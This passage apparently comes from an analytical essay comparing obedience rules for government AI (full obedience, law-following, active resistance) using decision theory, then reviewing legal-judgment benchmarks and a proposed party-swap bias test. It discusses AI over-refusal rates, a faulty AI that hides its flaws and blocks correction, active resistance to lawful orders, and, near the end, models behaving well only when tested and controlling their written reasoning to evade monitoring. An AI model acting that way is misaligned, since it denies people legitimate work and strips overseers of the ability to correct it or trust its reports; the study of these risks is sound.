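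Human bureaucracies already favour continuity, and this can affect one party more than the other. Spenkuch and colleagues found that the mix of Democrats and Republicans in the US career civil service hardly changes when a new president arrives. Presidents can replace political appointees, who hold only about 0.24% of federal posts. Democrats are the largest group in most parts of the civil service, so a Republican president usually inherits more officials from the opposing party than a Democratic president does. This gives some support to Rogan's complaint, although the study found that officers of both parties performed worse under the other party's president.

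AI could reduce this advantage, since a new government would not need to win over thousands of people. But AI could also increase the advantage. A model trained on the records of earlier governments might treat their practices as normal and any sharp departure as a warning sign. And a government that has just lost an election could use its last weeks in office to change the AI's instructions so that the AI flags its successor's first lawful orders as suspicious.

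## Step five: compare the two errors

An AI that readily refuses orders helps a would-be autocrat less but also obstructs a legitimate reformer more. Someone behind the veil has to measure both harms on one scale and decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

### Adding up the expected harm

Harsanyi's chooser would multiply each harm by its probability and add the results. For a single term of office, this gives

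**expected loss = *p* · *m* · *A* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *R***

where:

- *p* is the chance that the officeholder is a would-be autocrat
- *m* is the share of an autocrat's abusive orders that the AI wrongly obeys
- *A* is the loss if the AI obeys all of those orders
- *f* is the share of a legitimate officeholder's orders that the AI wrongly refuses
- *R* is the loss if the AI refuses all of those orders.

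The formula is a reconstruction using ordinary decision theory, and the values of *m*, *f*, *A* and *R* below are illustrative. Suppose *A* is 100 and *R* is 5, so that an autocrat with a fully obedient AI does as much harm as 20 terms in which a legitimate government can get nothing done. Three of the seven obedience rules are enough to show how the comparison works.

| Rule | *m* | *f* | Expected loss if *p* is 5% |
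|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | 1 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Follow the law | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.98 |
| Resist actively | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.35 |

The law-following AI loses about 1.5 from obeying autocrats (0.05 × 0.3 × 100) and 0.48 from refusing legitimate orders (0.95 × 0.1 × 5). The resisting AI cuts the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 2.85, because it obstructs legitimate officeholders, who make up 19 in 20.

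The best rule depends on *p*. With these numbers, the expected loss is 100*p* for the obedient AI, 0.5 + 29.5*p* for the law-following AI and 3 + 7*p* for the resisting AI. The first two are equal when *p* is 0.5/70.5, or about 0.7%. The last two are equal when *p* is 2.5/22.5, or about 11%. Full obedience is therefore best when *p* is below about 0.7%, following the law is best between about 0.7% and 11%, and active resistance is best above about 11%.

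Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the historical record suggested a range of about 3% to 12%. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this bounded uncertainty, meaning that people know roughly the range a probability falls in but not where in that range it is. Sunstein suggests that regulators check whether their decision would change anywhere in the range. For example, if a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they can go ahead without knowing more.

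Here the answer changes only near the top of the range. If *p* is 12%, the resisting AI has a loss of 3.84 and the law-following AI 4.04. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because the 12% is the chance that a term begins a substantial democratic decline, and only about 54% of such declines have ended in autocracy so far. If the others did no lasting harm, the average loss would be 54 instead of 100, and the law-following AI would again have the lower loss, 2.38 compared with 3.29. A chooser who uses a broad definition of autocrat to estimate *p* has to use the same definition to estimate *A*.

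### How much worse is an autocrat?

The values of *A* and *R* are harder to defend than the value of *p*, because they depend on what people care about. Fortunately, only their ratio affects the choice. It is worth moving to a stricter rule when

***p*/(1 − *p*) > (increase in *f* ÷ decrease in *m*) × *R*/*A***

For the move from following the law to active resistance, the right-hand side is (0.5 ÷ 0.2) × 5/100, or 0.125. The odds of an autocrat must therefore be better than one to eight. Other ratios give different switching points:

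| *A* as a multiple of *R* | Obedience is best below | Resistance is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 0.07% | 1.2% |

Following the law is best between the two switching points. If *p* is 5%, that is when an autocrat is between about 3 and 48 times as bad as a blocked government, so two people could disagree widely about the harm of autocracy and still choose the same rule. But someone who thinks an AI-assisted dictatorship would be hundreds of times worse than a government blocked for four years should, on these figures, prefer active resistance.

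The formula also treats harm as proportional to the number of orders obeyed, which describes a coup poorly. Suppose a plot needs five steps, and the AI wrongly obeys each one with probability 0.3. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the same false pretext fools the AI every time, the chance is 30%. The loss from a law-following AI could therefore be far below the 30 that the formula gives for an autocrat's term, or close to it. Copies of one model will probably make similar mistakes, which is a reason to be cautious about the lower figure.

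Nor is *p* really the same for every rule, since full obedience may encourage more leaders to try to escape removal.

### Choosing by the worst case

Someone using maximin ignores *p* and picks the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic method, minimax regret. Regret is the loss under the chosen rule minus the loss under the rule that would have been best given the officeholder who arrived. The chooser picks the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

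| Rule | Loss under an autocrat | Loss under a legitimate officeholder | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Follow the law | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Resist actively | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

If an autocrat takes command, active resistance is the best of the three rules, with a loss of 10. Choosing the law-following AI would then mean a regret of 20 (30 − 10). If a legitimate officeholder takes command, full obedience is the best rule, and choosing active resistance would mean a regret of 3. Both methods favour active resistance.

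They would still do so if only one officeholder in a million were a would-be autocrat. Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong when nobody can assign probabilities, because it assumes that people know them. But when people know the likely range, as they do here, he accepts that a version of the objection can succeed.

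Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people give up to avoid it. Active resistance is 20 better than following the law when the officeholder is an autocrat, and 2.5 worse when the officeholder is legitimate. The gain is eight times the loss, but at a *p* of 5%, legitimate officeholders are 19 times as common as autocrats. Rawls's conditions for using maximin also require that people care very little about what they give up. The Black families who waited 15 years for schools to desegregate after *Brown* would not have met that condition.

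In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but allowed that it could be attractive when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. An autocrat with an obedient AI might well be such a case. That is a good argument against full obedience, but it doesn't settle how far the AI should go beyond following the law.

Constitutional lawyers have had a similar argument about human officials. Vermeule's *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law* (2012) examines rules defended as precautions against dictatorship and other abuses of power. Harvard Law School's *Cautious precautionary principle* explains that people who reason this way treat any possible abuse as if it were certain. Vermeule prefers to weigh all the risks together. Posner's *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk* cites an appeals court ruling on appointments President Obama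 made during a Senate recess. The court seemed to fear that presidents would tyrannise the country by avoiding the Senate, and ignored the risk that important offices would stay empty.

One defence of precautions is that they correct for decision-makers' predictable biases. Vermeule replies in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that there are biases on every side. A company might train an AI to refuse too much because it fears a scandal, while a minister might underestimate the danger of obedience because the minister will be giving the orders.

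Vermeule also suggests that limits on presidents could provoke the abuses they are meant to prevent, though he admits this is a "remote" possibility. The review *A Fox in the Hedges* is highly sceptical of the idea. Forethought's warning about overcautious rules suggests that the risk may be greater with AI.

### When nobody can correct the AI

So far, the worst a resisting AI can do is frustrate a legitimate government for a term. But imperfect training could leave the AI with a mistaken idea of what counts as a legitimate order, and it might hide the problem or block attempts to fix it. The loss from resistance could then be as large as the loss from an autocrat, because voters could no longer change how the country is run.

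Suppose the losses in this case are 0 for an AI that obeys everything, 10 for one that follows the law and 100 for one that actively resists. The obedient AI does no harm here because it never acts on its mistaken ideas. The law-following AI wrongly refuses some orders, but it refuses openly and leaves people free to do the work themselves.

| Rule | Autocrat | Legitimate officeholder | Faulty AI that nobody can correct | Worst loss | Worst regret |
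|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Follow the law | 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Resist actively | 10 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both methods now favour following the law. The other two columns are unchanged, but the new one changes the result even if a faulty AI is unlikely, because maximin and minimax regret depend only on the largest figure for each rule. Active resistance looked safe when officeholders were the only danger considered. Once the AI is also a possible danger, both full obedience and active resistance can end in disaster, and following the law is the only rule that limits the loss in every case.

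The expected loss depends on how likely the faulty AI is, and even a small chance can change which option is better. When *p* is 12%, resistance is ahead of following the law by only 0.2, so a 0.23% chance of an uncorrectable AI, about one in 440, is enough to put following the law ahead.

Both worst-case methods are weak in that their results depend on what is included in the list. A company worried about its own model might include the faulty AI, while a campaigner worried about the president might leave it out, and each could claim to be following the cautious rule.

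The choice can also depend on which obedience rules are considered, because adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others, as Gray points out in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*. Suppose the loss from a faulty resisting AI is 25 instead of 100. With all three rules available, the largest regrets are 90 for full obedience, 20 for following the law and 25 for resistance, so the chooser follows the law. If full obedience, which the chooser had already rejected, is removed, the best available loss with a faulty AI rises from 0 to 10, and the largest regret from resistance falls from 25 to 15. The chooser now prefers resistance to following the law, although the losses from both are unchanged.

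Treating all the possibilities as equally likely does not solve the problem because, as *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) objects, the result then depends on how people divide them up. In the original comparison, giving an autocrat and a legitimate officeholder equal chances makes resistance the best rule. If the chooser instead lists a separate kind of legitimate officeholder for each of nine policy areas, the chance of an autocrat falls to one in ten and following the law becomes the best rule.

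A compromise is to rule out any obedience rule that could cause an intolerable loss, then choose the remaining rule with the lowest expected loss. Sunstein describes experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people preferred a similar approach to dividing up goods. They rejected both Rawls's and Harsanyi's principles and chose the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. If the chooser cannot accept a loss above 50, following the law is the only one of the three rules left. The chooser still has to decide which dangers to include, but this method makes them state openly what loss would be intolerable.

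### Which mistake can people undo?

The case for strict rules rests largely on the idea that wrongful obedience is harder to reverse than wrongful refusal. If an AI helps an autocrat cancel elections, voters lose the means of correcting the mistake. If it blocks a tax reform, the government can fix the AI, do the work another way or try again after the next election.

*A* and *R* can include the difference. Suppose an entrenched autocrat does 5 units of harm a year and has a 5% chance of losing power each year. The autocrat will last 20 years on average (1/0.05), so *A* is 100. Suppose a blocked government loses 1.25 units a year and has a 25% chance of overcoming the obstruction each year. The obstruction will last four years on average, so *R* is 5. *A* is 20 times *R* because the yearly harm is four times as large and lasts five times as long.

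Forethought's warning that an AI workforce could keep a ruler in power indefinitely therefore matters. If AI reduced the autocrat's yearly chance of losing power from 5% to 2%, autocratic rule would last 50 years on average and *A* would be 250. When *p* is 5%, active resistance would then have a slightly lower expected loss than following the law.

But entrenchment is a matter of degree, and Yoon lost power within months of declaring martial law. Obstruction can also last much longer than one term. If it took 15 years to overcome, as in the American South after *Brown*, *R* would be about 19. Following the law would then be best when *p* is between 2.6% and 32%.

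The argument from irreversibility also works against active resistance, because people can't easily retry a reform if the AI hides what stopped it.

### Reforms that cannot wait, and lost wars

A later attempt at reform doesn't help people who needed it sooner, such as the children who finished school before desegregation reached them. But the country usually keeps its ability to do better next time, which matters a great deal to everyone else.

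Losing a war can also end self-government. Suppose an army is invading, and the AI refuses lawful orders to move troops because it mistakes the sudden mobilisation for a coup. If the invader wins and abolishes elections, the refusal has ended self-government, as an autocrat would have.

In that situation *R* might be as large as *A*. If both are 100 and *p* is still 5%, the expected losses are 5 for full obedience, 11 for following the law and 57.5 for active resistance. Full obedience is now the best rule as long as *p* is below 12.5%.

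But would-be autocrats know that people obey more readily in a war, and may try to provoke an attack, as Yoon did. The chooser therefore needs the chance that an officeholder who gives an emergency order is a would-be autocrat, which may be higher than the chance for officeholders in general. If would-be autocrats are five times as likely as other leaders to give such an order, the odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, and *p* rises to about 21%. Following the law is then best again, even with *R* at 100, because its expected loss is 14.2 and that of full obedience is 20.8.

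An emergency can therefore justify either more obedience or less. A confirmed invasion makes refusal more harmful and is little evidence about the leader's motives. A vague threat that only the president's office can see may give more reason to suspect the leader while adding little to the harm of refusing. The AI could obey more readily when a legislature has declared war or allied governments report the same attack, because either is harder for a leader to fake.

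### How far to insulate a leader

In *Endogenous Political Institutions* (2004), the economists Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi studied a similar choice that did not involve AI. They asked how much power a society should give its leaders when some will use it for useful reforms and others will abuse it. They set out the mathematics in an earlier version (2002).

In their model, people choose a constitution before they know who will lead them or how reforms will affect them. The constitution fixes *M*, the share of the population that must object to block the leader. Aghion and colleagues call this the leader's insulation. If *M* is 0.4, objections from 40% of the population can stop the leader, who therefore needs the support of 60%.

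A good leader then proposes a reform that benefits people on average but leaves some worse off, while a bad leader tries to take people's property. The bad leader must spare a share 1 − *M* of the population to avoid being blocked, so each person's chance of being robbed is *M*. Raising *M* helps good reforms pass but exposes more people to theft.

Assuming that people care only about their average income, the best level of insulation is

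***M*\* = 1/2 − (2*ub*/*l*²*γ*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)**

Here *p* is the chance of a bad leader, as in the rest of this comparison, though Aghion and colleagues use it for the chance of a good one. A bad leader takes a share *b* of people's wealth, and *γ* measures the value of the reform. The variable *l* is how much people's gains from the reform vary, and *u* is the uncertainty about its overall effect. If the formula gives a negative number, the best *M* is zero, which lets any one person block the leader.

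People should therefore insulate leaders less when bad leaders are more likely or can take more, and more when reforms are more valuable. Suppose the other values make the term in the first pair of brackets equal to 1. If *p* is 5%, objections from about 45% of the population should be enough to block the leader. If *p* is 12%, 36% should be enough. If *p* is one third or more, any single person should have a veto.

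The model leaves out the greatest danger from an autocrat, which is lasting entrenchment. It has only one leader, who makes one decision, so a bad leader can steal but cannot cancel the next election. Including entrenchment would require raising *b*, which would strengthen the case for limits. The model also fixes the chance of a bad leader, although an office with weak limits might attract more bad leaders.

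When there are no bad leaders, the best *M* is one half rather than one, because people would still want a majority to be able to stop a reform that turned out badly for most of them. In the expected-loss formula, by contrast, an AI that obeys everything causes no harm if *p* is zero, because the formula treats every order from a legitimate officeholder as worth carrying out. But voters do the blocking in the model, so the model supports giving a legislature or a referendum the power to stop an order more than it supports giving that power to an AI.

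Aghion and colleagues also considered people who write a constitution without a veil. A minority that knows it will always choose the leader will want that leader to be hard to block, and in the extreme case a dictator will choose an *M* of 1. The economists found some support for this when they compared 69 democracies with 41 autocracies. The chance that two random people belonged to different ethnic groups was 31% in the average democracy and 57% in the average autocracy. They suggest that dominant groups in divided societies insulate their leaders to keep other groups from having a say. The link was only about half as strong after they accounted for income, and it could have other causes, but it fits the worry that a party certain of staying in power would choose an obedient AI.

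### Friction when nobody is an autocrat

*Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson 2008) makes a different case for limiting a legitimate president's control. Presidents may match the typical voter's views on average, but each one is usually to the left or the right of that voter. Stephenson compares them to an archer who misses by ten inches, half the time to the left and half to the right. Another archer who always misses by two inches to the right is biased but lands much closer to the target.

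In Stephenson's model, presidents can move the bureaucracy towards their own position, but each further step takes more time and political capital. Policy therefore ends up between the president's position and the bureaucracy's original one. Suppose one president is 4 points to the left of the typical voter, the next is 4 points to the right, and the bureaucracy is always 4 points to the right. If presidents have complete control, policy is always 4 points away from the voter. If policy instead ends up halfway between the president and the bureaucracy, it matches the voter's view under the first president and is 4 points away under the second. On average the voter is better off, even though the bureaucracy is biased and has no special expertise.

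A law-following AI would remove most of this friction. It would carry out a lawful order to move policy 4 points as readily as one to move it 1 point, and the president would not have to use political capital to persuade it. So even if no president broke the law, replacing officials with such an AI might produce larger policy swings after each election than most voters want.

That doesn't mean an AI should resist lawful orders the way a reluctant official might. A legislature could get a similar effect by requiring a public consultation before large changes, and voters would know who had imposed the delay. Stephenson also finds that the best amount of friction falls when presidents are closer to the typical voter, when the bureaucracy is more biased, or when voters are more likely to need sudden changes. A country that needs to overhaul its health system may want less friction than one whose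 main parties agree on most things.

### Different rules for different orders

A single rule for every order can block acceptable orders along with harmful ones. In *Constitutional Rules* (Aidt and Giovannoni, 2004), people choosing a constitution behind a veil of ignorance know that some reforms will harm the losers much more than other reforms will. If one rule must cover every reform, a rule strict enough to stop the worst may block nearly all of them. One solution is to set stricter rules for policy areas where serious harm is more likely, as a bill of rights does.

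The same idea works for obedience rules, because *A* and *R* differ from one task to another. For road repairs, the harm an autocrat could do with an obedient AI might be no greater than the harm a legitimate minister would suffer from one that refused everything. When *A* and *R* are equal, full obedience is best until *p* reaches 12.5%. An order to arrest legislators is different because a legitimate officeholder loses little by waiting for a judge, while an autocrat may gain control of the country. The categories can fail, though, if someone describes an order to close the roads around parliament as a repair.

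Aidt and Giovannoni also consider giving people a limited number of vetoes. The limit gives people a reason to save their vetoes for the most harmful proposals, as long as they know the likely harm before the decision. With government AI, the opposition in parliament might be able to pause five orders each term until a court ruled on them. An opposition that used all five pauses on orders about road repairs would have none left if the minister ordered the AI to postpone an election.

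## Step six: check whether the AI can tell the cases apart

For illustration, the last comparison assumed that the law-following AI wrongly obeyed 30% of an autocrat's abusive orders and wrongly refused 10% of a legitimate officeholder's orders. A real system's error rates depend on how well it can recognise an abusive order, which constitutional lawyers often find hard too.

### Autocrats with lawyers

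*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes elected leaders who use their mandates and lawful reforms, rather than soldiers, to remove the checks on their own power. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan packed the Constitutional Court with judges of his choosing and gave it many more cases to hear. Viktor Orbán did much the same in Hungary a year later. A court with more cases needs more judges, so critics could not tell whether the leaders were helping the courts or capturing them. An AI asked to process the appointments would have the same difficulty.

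These leaders seldom jail their opponents. Opponents lose their jobs, lose benefits on technicalities, or face eviction over small violations. A government AI could handle thousands of such decisions, and each might look correct when judged only by its own file.

Scheppele thinks the public learned to watch for the wrong signs, such as tanks in the streets and states of emergency. A model trained on the same history might make the same mistake, flagging Yoon's martial law but missing a cut in the retirement age for judges, which in Hungary opened up nearly half the lower-court presidencies.

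According to Scheppele, a better sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that check the leader. But that pattern spans many orders and can take years to appear, and Erdoğan and Vladimir Putin had both governed for years before their plans became clear. Other leaders begin to concentrate power and then stop. Rafael Correa of Ecuador obtained a new constitution with a much stronger presidency, but when he later failed to extend his term, he accepted that and let an election choose his successor. An AI that refused to help with that constitution would have blocked a change that 64% of voters approved.

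Legitimate reformers also test the law's limits. A housing minister might use an old emergency statute to take over empty flats, in a way no court has considered. In Scheppele's view, a politician who plays hardball becomes an autocrat by undermining the constitution's checks on executive power. That suggests an AI should look more at what an order does to courts, elections and the legislature than at how bold it is. It should also ignore the leader's ideology, because a leader who wants a more religious or a more socialist country may still be willing to lose the next election. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* notes that Scheppele separates promoting an ideology from using law to build an autocracy.

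Splitting a plan into harmless-looking tasks makes it even harder to recognize. Suppose a minister divides a plan among ten agents, and each is only 1% likely to refuse, as it would be with any innocent order. The chance that all ten obey is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A single system that read every order could notice that the road closures and the cancelled building passes fall on the same morning. But whoever controlled that system could watch the whole government, including any official trying to report an abuse.

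### Whose reading of the law

A minister may also attach a legal opinion that the order is lawful. The AI could accept the opinion, predict what a court would decide, or rely on its own reading of the law.

| Whose reading | Under a would-be autocrat | Under a legitimate reformer |
|---|---|---|
| The officeholder's lawyers | Gives little protection if the lawyers are compliant | Causes few wrongful refusals |
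| The courts | Works while the courts are independent | May block a new reading that judges would have accepted |
| The AI's own | Could still work after the courts fall | Could repeat one mistake in every office, against the courts' view |

Orbán's government took three years to capture Hungary's constitutional court. An AI that predicted the court's rulings might have protected people during that time, but afterwards it would have been predicting the decisions of Orbán's appointees. A government could tell the AI to keep following the court as it stood on some earlier date, but then judges properly appointed after that date would have no influence on it.

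If the AI interprets the law itself, somebody has to choose its method. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether it should follow a law's words or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an AI that follows the words will find loopholes, while one that follows the purpose needs the kind of moral judgment that following the law was supposed to avoid. The Hungarian retirement rule shows the difficulty. Its words only set an age, so an AI that reads only the words applies it. An AI that considers the rule's purpose might refuse, but it might also refuse a reformer who lowers the retirement age to make room for younger judges.

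A reasonable compromise is for the AI to follow a binding court ruling where one exists and otherwise to follow its prediction of what an independent court would decide. In doubtful cases, it could defer to the officeholder's lawyers, unless the order would weaken a court, an election or the legislature.

Even this simple scheme fails if the AI believes whatever the minister types. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. A digital signature could prove that the attorney general wrote an opinion, but not that the opinion is right.

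An AI can also be too good at spotting illegality. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. A large reform will probably miss a reporting deadline or break a forgotten procedural rule. An AI that refused to continue each time would be right about the law but would obstruct a legitimate government.

### One bad order in 10,000

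Most orders are routine, even those from a would-be autocrat. Suppose that one officeholder in 20 is a would-be autocrat, as before, and that one in 500 of a would-be autocrat's orders serves the power grab. One order in 10,000 is then abusive. Suppose also that the AI correctly judges 99% of abusive orders and 99% of legitimate ones.

Out of a million orders, 100 are abusive and the AI catches 99 of them. It also wrongly refuses 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 legitimate orders. That is about 100 legitimate orders refused for each abuse caught. In general,

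**legitimate orders refused per abuse caught = (1 − *b*) · *f* ÷ [*b* · (1 − *m*)]**

where *b* is the share of orders that are abusive, and *f* and *m* are the rates of wrongful refusal and wrongful obedience. To bring the ratio down to one, the AI could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate order in 10,000.

It may be worth accepting 100 wrongful refusals for each abusive order refused if an abusive order does more than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Arresting legislators, for example, probably does more than 100 times as much harm as delaying a road repair. But if about 99 in every 100 refusals are mistakes, officials will get used to overriding them and may override the correct one too.

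The result changes if the AI refuses only a few grave kinds of order, which might include detaining politicians, postponing elections, closing the legislature and defying a court. The table still assumes that the AI is 99% accurate. It also assumes that half of the abuses fall within the gravest 1% of orders, and 30% within the gravest 0.1%.

| Orders the AI may refuse | Number | Abusive | Abuses caught | Legitimate orders refused | Refused per abuse caught |
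|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| Gravest 1% | 10,000 | 50 | about 50 | about 100 | 2 |
| Gravest 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 | about 30 | about 10 | 0.3 |

If the list covers 1% of orders, wrongful refusals fall by 99% and the AI still catches half of the abuses. The other half would probably include many of the firings and benefit cuts that Scheppele describes. A government would need another protection against those, such as records that a court can inspect.

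Assuming 99% accuracy is also too generous for grave orders, because those are the ones lawyers argue about. If the AI is right about only 90% of the gravest 1%, it catches 45 abuses and wrongly refuses 995 legitimate orders. That is about 22 wrongful refusals for each abuse it catches, which is much worse than two but still far better than 101.

The AI could also send suspicious orders to a second person instead of refusing them. If it could question any order, the reviewers would have about 10,100 to read. At half an hour each, that is roughly three people's work for a year, a manageable load for a government that issues a million orders. But reviewers who find 99 false alarms for every real abuse may stop reading carefully. With the 1% list and 99% accuracy, they would have about 150 orders to read, and one in three would be a real abuse.

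### Do models notice illegitimate authority?

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models consider legitimacy when someone asks for help breaking a rule. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. In the control cases, the rule was fair and came from a proper authority. In the rest, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was unjust, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. In one case, a shopkeeper wants to evade a military junta's curfew. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could have defended the rule.

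They sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Another AI judged whether each reply contained advice the person could use. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgments and almost always agreed.

The models helped in 4.2% of the control cases and 24.6% of the others. They helped most often, 32.9% of the time, when the authority had no right to make the rule. Legitimacy therefore made a clear difference, but the models still declined about two-thirds of those requests. The risk of giving out dangerous information explains only some of the refusals. When the rule was defective and a useful answer required no such information, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

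The models also differed greatly. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to break defective rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair ones, so it was generally more permissive. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 10.8% of requests to break defective rules. Pattison and colleagues thought Claude and Gemini did best, though no model helped often with breaking defective rules and rarely with breaking fair ones.

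In more than half of the refusals, the model first discussed what might be wrong with the rule. A model can apparently identify a problem with an authority without acting on it. The human reviewers thought the AI judge overcredited models with such discussion, so the true share may be lower.

None of this directly measures how a government AI would treat a minister's order. The people in the study were citizens trying to evade rules, so a model that won't help a shopkeeper evade the junta's curfew might or might not help the junta enforce it. "Illegitimate authority" also covered much milder cases than a coup, such as a flight attendant who wrongly tells a passenger to delete photographs. The researchers kept only obvious injustices, so we can infer little from the results about ambiguous cases like the Turkish and Hungarian court reforms.

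### Tests of legal judgment

AI has improved quickly at law. In 2022, GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams was a B. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had received several A+ grades, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues.

Practical legal work is harder. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,235 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives a model a folder of documents and a short request like one from a law firm partner. The model met 90.8% of the graders' criteria, but every criterion in only 19.1% of tasks. A client might not mind one omission in a long memo, but in an obedience decision the omitted point could be the court ruling that makes the order unlawful.

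The two figures also show that the mistakes cluster, so the model evidently handles some tasks very well and others badly. The median task had 56 criteria, and if mistakes fell at random, the model would complete a task of that size perfectly less than 1% of the time. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the few disputed orders that matter most.

Researchers disagree about whether AI can do a judge's job. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists several recent studies of the question, including Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. Judges' decisions are also hard to predict, because written opinions often leave out part of the reasoning. Models do resemble human jurors in some ways. For example, when deciding whether someone was negligent, both give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and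 effectiveness. This resemblance is encouraging for legal duties that depend on what a reasonable person would have done, but less so for coups, which jurors have little experience of judging.

### Tests of political even-handedness

An AI's legal skill is no protection if it applies the law more strictly to one party. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, but from opposing political positions. An AI grader checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model scores badly if it gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other bullet points.

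| Model | Date of results | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

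Small gaps in the table mean little, because some models ran with their companies' standing instructions and others without. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own testing found GPT-5 less politically biased than its earlier models. That does not conflict with GPT-5's 89%, since OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests and there is no generally agreed definition of political bias.

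The October score comes from a post by Anthropic about the midterm elections. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) compared that score with a small test of its own, in which a judge model from another company found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. The test is too small to confirm the 99%, because a model that was even-handed only 95% of the time would still get a perfect score about 16% of the time.

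The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 results, including its own, and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer failed to do what the user had asked while sounding helpful and neutral, as a biased official might.

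These tests change the viewpoint in a request. A model could write equally good essays for and against a border wall and still be quicker to suspect one party's president of abusing power. None of the tests described here gives a model a government order and changes only the party of the person who issued it, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

### How to run a party-swap test

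The test gives an AI the same order twice, changing only the officeholder's party. If the order affects the opposing party, its target has to change too. For example, a Democratic president orders an audit of Republican donors in one version, and a Republican president orders an audit of Democratic donors in the other.

The orders should include ordinary ones, clear abuses and, above all, disputed cases, where bias can have the most effect. Some orders are more plausible from one party. A Republican president who restored a long list of environmental rules would seem odd, and that might affect the model's response. Testers could pair such orders by direction, with one president tightening a rule and the other loosening a similar one, and report those results separately.

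They should also test clues that suggest a party, such as a president's home state or favourite phrases. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues warn that a model might learn, without being taught to, to refuse men more often than women because men commit more violent crime. A model could learn a similar shortcut about politicians.

An AI that obeys everything or refuses everything would treat both parties identically and pass. The test therefore needs a second comparison, in which the party stays the same and the officeholder's conduct changes. For example, the president has complied with a court ruling in one version and publicly defied it in the other. A good model's answers should change a lot when the conduct changes and hardly at all when the party does.

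Testers should count more than refusals, because the AI might also obey one party more slowly, ask it for more paperwork or do worse work for it, as human contracting officers do. Graders should check what actually happened, such as whether the payments went out, without knowing which party gave the order.

Suppose testers run 1,000 pairs and the AI treats both presidents alike in 960 of them. In the other 40, it refuses only the Republican 28 times and only the Democrat 12 times. An unbiased AI would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The gap in refusal rates is 1.6 percentage points, or 160 more refusals for the Republican in 10,000 similar orders. Testers should decide how large a gap is acceptable, and both parties should agree to that limit, before anyone knows which party the AI refuses more often. At these rates, a test with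 only 36 pairs would probably produce just one or two unequal results, too few to show a bias.

Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Hernandez Delgado uses the term "performative compliance" for an AI that behaves lawfully during a test and differently once oversight weakens. If a model saw identical orders from invented presidents of opposite parties side by side, it could easily guess the purpose of the test and give matching answers. Testers should therefore present each order in a separate session, among realistic case files.

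Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal the trick. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of its most capable models at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

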